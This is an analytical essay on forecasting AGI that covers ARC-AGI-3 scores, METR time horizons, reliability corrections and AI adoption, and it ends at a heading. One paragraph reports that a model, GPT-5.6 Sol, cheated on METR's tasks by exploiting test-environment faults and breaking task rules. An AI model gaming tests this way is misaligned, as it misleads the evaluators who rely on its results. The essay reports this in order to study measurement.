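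Astra's other score, 99.9%, got more attention. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The harness with OpenAI's features also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the game's history when it gets long. A person who forgot everything except their notes after each move would probably do worse too. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, far above its best result without them.

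Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other companies' models, because all of them use the same standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Older models would also have gained from OpenAI's features, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes for Sol.

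The 99.9% score is still meaningful because the features behind it are general and any developer can use them. Human players also remember their earlier moves. A score from a harness with strategies for particular games would be much weaker evidence of general ability. In the foundation's early trials, one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

With OpenAI's features, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even when it solved a game.

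How much the result shows about general learning depends partly on how OpenAI trained Astra, which ARC Prize does not report. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code while solving a puzzle from one of those versions, although nobody had given it the code.

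The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is therefore good evidence that models can now learn some unfamiliar tasks, but it may exaggerate how quickly that ability is growing. ARC Prize calls it "meaningful progress towards generalization" and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much ordinary work.

### The limits that sceptics describe

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus published a list of language models' weaknesses that he had drafted in the summer of 2025. He wrote that the models struggled with unfamiliar situations, lacked stable models of the world, invented facts, planned badly and rarely worked without human help. Language models have changed a great deal since then, so each claim needs checking against newer results.

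ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against his claims about planning and unfamiliar situations, at least for small, orderly problems. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. These notes were a working, though very simple, model of a world, and Astra used them to plan several moves ahead.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that systems trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world behaves, which children learn by watching and handling things. Success in turn-based games on a grid is little evidence against this view.

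Marcus's complaint about invented facts still holds. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes a test of factual knowledge and invented answers, scored from −100 to +100, on which the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54. Models are improving. TNW reports that Astra's rate of invented answers on a similar test was 51%, down from 92% for the model it replaced. But 51% is still far too high for work in which nobody checks the answers.

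Marcus also points out that specialised programs beat language models at chess, poker and navigation. This is a poor argument against AGI, since specialised programs beat people at chess too. An AGI would have to do cognitive work as well as people do, and people use chess programs when they need them.

Models also remain uneven. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of economically valuable tasks, banking support and reasoning over long documents, despite its huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi found a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, but the test results alone show that a big gain in one area need not bring gains in others.

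One explanation for this unevenness is that models still depend heavily on what companies train them to do. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a domain if the model already knows enough about the subject and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Software and formal mathematics meet both conditions. In many other kinds of work, such as managing staff, nobody can write a program that marks each decision right or wrong.

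Assembling the knowledge and building the checks for each domain is expensive, so companies start with the domains where they expect a profit. Because people still have to do this preparation, today's AI is more like expert systems than it first appears. The main difference is that one model keeps what it learns in every domain and can combine it.

The results from late 2026 are mostly consistent with this account. AI's most impressive gains have been in mathematics, programming and puzzles, which have answers that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3 would be an important exception if OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games.

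Today's models are also weak at physical tasks. Brooks argues that robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because video doesn't record touch. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is a real advance, but it covers only one task and means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. Poor dexterity matters a great deal for forecasts of HLMI or full automation, but little for forecasts of AGI.

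### Measuring generality directly

Researchers can assess a model's generality by testing a wide range of mental abilities and counting how many it has, instead of inferring generality from benchmarks built for other purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each 10 points, so that 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Marcus and Eric Schmidt co-wrote the paper, though they disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress.

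| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

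The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but GPT-5 gained nothing over GPT-4 in storing memories, retrieving knowledge or speed. Those three abilities account for 23 of its 43 missing points. Extending the total's rate of increase to predict 100% in early 2029 therefore assumes that all three will start to improve.

The most serious weakness is the zero for storing memories, which means that a model doesn't keep what it learns from experience after its training ends. If someone corrects it on Monday, it will probably make the same mistake on Tuesday unless the correction is still in the text it receives. Developers get around this by giving models long documents to read or a way to search saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds can make a model look more general than it is, and that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. ARC-AGI-3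 doesn't show whether newer models have overcome this weakness, because Astra's notes need to last only for a single game.

Adding up the scores can hide a weakness like this. A model with 90% overall and no lasting memory would seem close to AGI, but it couldn't learn a job as a new employee does. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh for such a useful system. The paper acknowledges that other weights would also be reasonable and recommends reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

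Using human tests on machines is also a problem. In people, a good vocabulary is a sign of other mental abilities because they tend to go together, but a language model may have a large vocabulary only because it was trained on a lot of text. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any wider ability to reason. For this reason, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

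Neither approach directly measures economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not predict automation. A model could score 100% without the specialist knowledge an accountant needs, and a model with a much lower score could do a large share of an accountant's tasks.

### Comparing causes

A forecaster can decide how much a past failure should count by naming its cause and asking whether today's models share it.

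| Past case | Cause | Do today's models share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue could only play chess | Its method needed fixed rules and a clear winner | Partly. They attempt open-ended work but improve most where a computer can check the answer |
| R1 could only configure computer orders | People had to write rules for each domain | Mostly not, though companies still prepare data and checks for many domains |
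| Scan-reading software did worse at new hospitals | The images differed from those in its training | Partly. They now cope with some unfamiliar problems, at least in simple games |
| Robotaxis arrived years late | Rare situations, in which a mistake can kill someone | Yes for unsupervised work with costly mistakes, much less for drafts that someone checks |
| Computers did not match people by 2010, as Moravec predicted | He assumed that enough computing power would lead to AGI | This depends on the forecaster, since some still make the same assumption |

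The proposed cause of a past failure has to be specific enough that someone could have noticed it beforehand and can now test for it. "AI is always overhyped" fits every failure, so it gives no way to tell whether the next system will be different. "It was only a chess program" is too narrow, because it would excuse any system that does something other than play chess.

A forecaster who finds that today's models share none of the known causes of narrowness in earlier systems should give the record of narrow AI less weight, but not ignore it, because the models may have a limit that nobody has identified yet. In 1985, for example, someone could have correctly argued that expert systems avoided the main problem of the 1960s programs, which had too many possibilities to search. Expert systems still stayed narrow, because people had to write their rules.

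Researchers have already identified the lack of lasting memory as a limit, and a company could test for it fairly cheaply by giving a model the same office job for four weeks, with no retraining and nobody rewriting its instructions. It could then compare the model's mistakes in the first and last weeks. Most new employees would make far fewer mistakes in the last week.

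## Extending capability trends and correcting for reliability

Forecasters usually estimate when AI could handle a job that takes four weeks of office work (about 160 hours) by extrapolating from the time horizons METR measures on shorter software tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation finds the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

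It then gives each task to the model six times and records how often the model succeeds. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

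A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

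METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The series so far

The figures below for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), those for GPT-5 from the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR published the figures for Mythos Preview in May 2026.

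| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
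| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours | At most 0.19 |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. On the larger set, GPT-5's 50% horizon is about three hours.

Estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing depend on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and a later chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

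Another measure also suggests a doubling time of about four months. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), recent growth is 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate and 16.4 on OpenAI's version of the index. At those rates, the horizon would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months. The two measures aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

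### Why the latest figures are so uncertain

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained to show its upper limit. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

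Cheating makes the newer results harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 long tasks, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR excludes the tasks on which it cheated. The 100 tasks could therefore be longer or shorter than the model's 50% horizon, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

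METR has since widened its tests. In September METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 using five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, this update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

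### From 16 hours to a working month

A full-time working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours. To grow that much, the 50% horizon would have to double about 3.4 times.

- At 89 days per doubling, this takes about 10 months.
- At four months, it takes about 14 months.
- At 196 days, it takes about 22 months.

Counting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, those periods end in February 2027, around June 2027 and early 2028.

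These dates assume the April horizon was exactly 16 hours. If it was actually 8.5 hours, it must double 4.3 times, which takes 17 months at the four-month rate. If it was 55 hours, it must double 1.6 times, which takes six months, a period that ended in October 2026. Uncertainty about the starting point therefore moves the date almost as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest rates.

A 167-hour horizon would still be well short of AGI. It would mean only that a model succeeds about half the time on month-long software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels. In a field where the horizon is 100 times shorter, reaching 167 hours would take another 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months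 at the four-month rate.

METR's times also come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as a month's work might take an experienced employee only a few days. Most jobs also involve other people and changing goals, and they require lasting memory, which GPT-5 lacked in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

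Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher, but those estimates are converted from index scores. METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Mythos Preview, which is roughly 12 to 21 times the internal figures, although those figures may include newer models.

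The real-work horizon seems to be growing. According to iXBT, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and the autumn from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the autumn than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which suggests that the horizon doubled at least once in roughly seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the gain might not come from better models.

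### Correcting for reliability

Many jobs need much better than a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's chart has no data at 95% or 99%. METR says a reliable 99% figure would require many more tasks, all very short. Forecasters therefore have to estimate high-reliability horizons with a mathematical model.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest correction for reliability in his 2025 paper. He measured a task's length by how long it takes a human and assumed that a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of the task. Under this assumption, a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days without failing.

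In general, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T, where T is the 50% horizon. To find the length at which success equals some other rate p, set the two equal and take logarithms:

horizon at p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The ratio of the logarithms is 0.32 for 80% reliability and 0.0145 for 99%. A 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore corresponds to about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it would be less than a minute and a half.

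The same model shows how much longer the wait for a working month becomes if the work has to be reliable.

| Required success rate | Horizon now, by Ord's model | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 80% | 5 hours | 5.0 | 15 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 9.5 | 28 months | 38 months | 61 months |

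Raising reliability from 50% to 99% adds 6.1 doublings, almost twice as many as lengthening tasks from 16 hours to a month. A forecaster who expects AI to do month-long software projects by mid-2027 could, without contradiction, expect that it won't do them unsupervised until 2029.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The model gives about five hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured about three (Naam reads the chart as four). All four ratios in the table above are also below the predicted 0.32, and Opus 4.5's is less than a third of that.

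### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on. If the curve's parameter k is 1, the risk is constant, as Ord assumed. If k is below 1, the risk falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for humans.

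This persuaded Ord to give up his original assumption. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that most models have a k of about 0.6. To use this value in the correction, raise the ratio of the logarithms to the power 1/k. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then gives:

- about 2.4 hours at 80%, compared with 5 hours under a constant risk;
- about 50 seconds at 99%, compared with 14 minutes.

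METR's measured 80% horizon of three hours lies between the two predictions. A lower k also raises the predicted success rate on tasks much longer than the 50% horizon. On a task of 160 hours, ten times that horizon, a model would succeed about 0.1% of the time if the risk of failure is constant, but 6% of the time if k is 0.6.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well. The two curves agree closely in the middle and diverge at the ends, where there is little data. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

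There is also a more basic problem with the claim that risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.)

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a horizon of 100 hours. Within each task, the hourly risk of failure stays constant. The average success rate at four hours is 52%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks. If every task carried the same risk, doubling the length to eight hours would square that rate, giving 27%. In this example the average is 47%, because the model was already failing most of the hard tasks at four hours and its success rate on the easy ones has barely fallen. Someone looking only at the averages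 would wrongly conclude that the model became more dependable as it worked.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If a model succeeds half the time overall, two attempts at a task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task is a coin toss, but 50% of the time if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that risk rises during a task. But this depends on assumptions that METR's data can't test, including that separate attempts are independent. In the newer data, the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

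Retrying helps when a model's failures are random, provided someone can recognise a good answer. It is useless on tasks the model always fails, but an employer can learn which those are and keep them for people. The distinction also affects the restated version of Brockman's forecast, which requires at least 16 successes in 20 attempts on each of 950 tasks out of 1,000. A model that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest would pass on 500, while a model with a 50% chance on every task would pass on about six, although both have the same average success rate.

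### Why benchmark scores mislead in both directions

Time horizons were meant partly to avoid a problem with ordinary benchmarks, whose scores can't go above 100%. Even when models improve steadily, their scores follow an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then climbing quickly and leveling off near the top.

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, is an extreme example. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, which could have happened through doubling roughly every six weeks. At that rate, the score would have gone from 5% to 18% in the first three months, then to 79% in the next six. Six months before the launch it would have been 0.3%, and a sceptic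 could have said that AI had made no progress.

This doesn't prove that ability grew steadily. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so a small gain in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Converting scores to odds is reasonable, but other scales could be chosen.

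The two Tier 4 scores also come from different sets of problems. The first was on the original 50, while Astra's 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43, of which it solved 42. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain, but its exact size is meaningless because the set of problems changed. With only one problem left unsolved, the test also can't measure how much better the next model is than Astra.

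Flaws in a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that repaired everything correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A score of 81% could therefore reflect programming skill or memory of the problems, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

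Clean task design probably inflates scores more than either fault. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its task times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks rarely penalize mistakes or involve working with anyone else, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Witkin goes too far when he says that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI might replace many workers. A model that couldn't finish a clean 16-hour task would be unlikely to finish a messy one, so the horizon is still a useful rough upper limit.

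The speed-up since 2024 may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### What could bend the trend

All the dates above assume the doubling time stays the same. The next table starts with a four-month doubling time and changes it slightly with each doubling. The 99% column uses Ord's constant risk.

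| What happens to the doubling time | Wait for a working month at 50% | Wait for a working month at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 25 months |
| No change | 14 months | 38 months |
| Each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | 18 months | 118 months |

A modest slowdown adds four months to the first forecast and almost seven years to the second. Extrapolating over three or four doublings is fairly safe, but a forecast that needs nine or ten depends mostly on what happens to whatever drives the growth.

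Computing power is one limit on how long capability trends can continue. Companies have been putting more of it into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. A company that uses 5% of its computing power for this can expand it up to 20-fold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models and predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of spending on computing. Electricity may also become a limit, since new power plants and grid connections often take years to build.

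A shortage of suitable training data could also limit the trend. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with results that someone can grade quickly. Companies can generate huge numbers of programming problems, but it might take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The trend could therefore continue on METR's software tasks while slowing on work that requires judgment.

Safety pauses would also delay the dates, though sometimes by less than they seem to. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Holding back a finished model delays deployment, but the capability already exists inside the company. A six-month halt to training would delay later capabilities by up to six months, and by less if researchers kept improving their methods during the halt.

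The best evidence for faster growth comes from Anthropic, where METR examined internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the change to the company's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam, who is more doubtful, thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it.

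METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this disagreement. METR saw no major limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the work. Even if METR is right, 12 months is about three doublings at the four-month rate, so its conclusion supports the forecast for 50% success much more than the one for 99%.

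In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest version of the argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back AI research. He still considers it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later.

If the doubling time of the 50% time horizon fell from four months to two, the wait for the horizon to reach one working month would fall from 14 months to seven. But forecasters shouldn't halve the doubling time just because of METR's findings at Anthropic. The four-month figure already reflects models released after October 2025, including Anthropic's own, so halving it would count part of the acceleration twice.

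## What adoption and economic data say about capability

AI has changed the economy little, even though models may already be able to complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. The data on firms and jobs could fit two explanations. AI may be weaker than its test scores suggest, as sceptics believe, or it may be capable but companies haven't yet worked out how to use it.

### Why adoption could take decades

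Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the progress of a technology into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The table follows Narayanan's slides of that title from a World Bank conference.

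| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
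| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Slow adoption also holds back invention, because developers learn how a product fails by watching people use it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars, by contrast, took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could test each improvement only by cautiously driving more miles on real roads.

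*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs so much data, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less testing. That is a good answer for the first two stages, but it does little about the fourth, because learning faster doesn't speed up changes in the law. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

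In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their theory therefore doesn't imply that AI is weak, though people often cite it as evidence of that. They were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, and wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have reduced anyone's interest either. If they are right, economic data will look much the same for years whether AI is weak or strong, so a sceptic who accepts their theory can't use the slow economy to argue that the models are poor.

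### Electric motors and the J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. In the 1880s a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers replaced this system between 1880 and 1930 with electric motors that drove individual machines. The motors saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater benefit was that factories could get more output from the same capital and labour.

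Edison introduced his electric lamp in 1879 and his first central power stations soon after. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the economic historian Paul David (1990) estimates that they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Manufacturing productivity didn't start growing markedly faster until after the First World War.

The delay occurred because the larger gains from electric motors often required a new building, and few owners would pull down a sound factory to get one. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts saved some fuel and little else. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft.

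The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern in the statistics the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around a new tool. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The better way of working they develop is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. If the ten then return to production and the firm makes 120 units a year, productivity is 20% above its starting level. On a graph, the dip followed by the climb looks like a J.

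The J-curve shows that low productivity growth is compatible with a very useful technology, but it isn't evidence that the technology is useful, because a firm that wastes a year reorganising around a bad tool shows the same dip. One way to tell the two cases apart is to follow the firms that reorganised first. If after several years they are no more productive than rivals that carried on as before, the dip was probably just a loss.

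### Can AI spread faster than machinery?

The AI Futures Project thinks the factory is a poor comparison, because a general-purpose model fits into existing work much as a newly hired assistant does. To use Epic's sepsis warning system, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to patient records and train staff. A doctor can get ChatGPT's feedback on a treatment plan by typing it in. The group also argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, so it matters little that some institutions hold back for years.

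*Lab vs. Life* adds that capable AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to redesign jobs around them. Electric motors couldn't plan the factory redesigns they required, but if an AI system could plan and carry out much of a company's reorganisation, the J-curve would be shorter and shallower. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, so it applies far more to AGI than to anything companies can buy now, although even AGI would have to wait for permits.

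The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates AI had reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how much people use it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies that AI saved about 15 minutes per hour of use. At that rate, even people who used AI for all their work would save only a quarter of their time.

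*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that the survey leaves out companies whose own software calls a model automatically, and so probably misses the heaviest use. This objection is fair for 2024 and stronger now that agents work for hours without human input.

ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months are weaker evidence than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it apparently had only 200 million a year later, and that Threads, a social network, grew just as quickly at first but then proved somewhat disappointing. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which is its spread into how people work. OpenAI released its first "thinking" models to ChatGPT users almost immediately, but nearly a year later, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

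Survey estimates of how many doctors use AI depend on what the survey asks. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. "Clinical decisions" could include checking a drug dose once, which may explain some of the gap, and the samples probably differed too. Neither figure measures how often the AI changed what the doctor did.

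Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what people from both sides agreed on. At a workshop in July 2025, they had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. Both sides expected AI to spread gradually until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans. Both thought the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did when they wrote. Slow adoption in 2026 or 2027 therefore can't favour either side.

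### When slow adoption counts against capability

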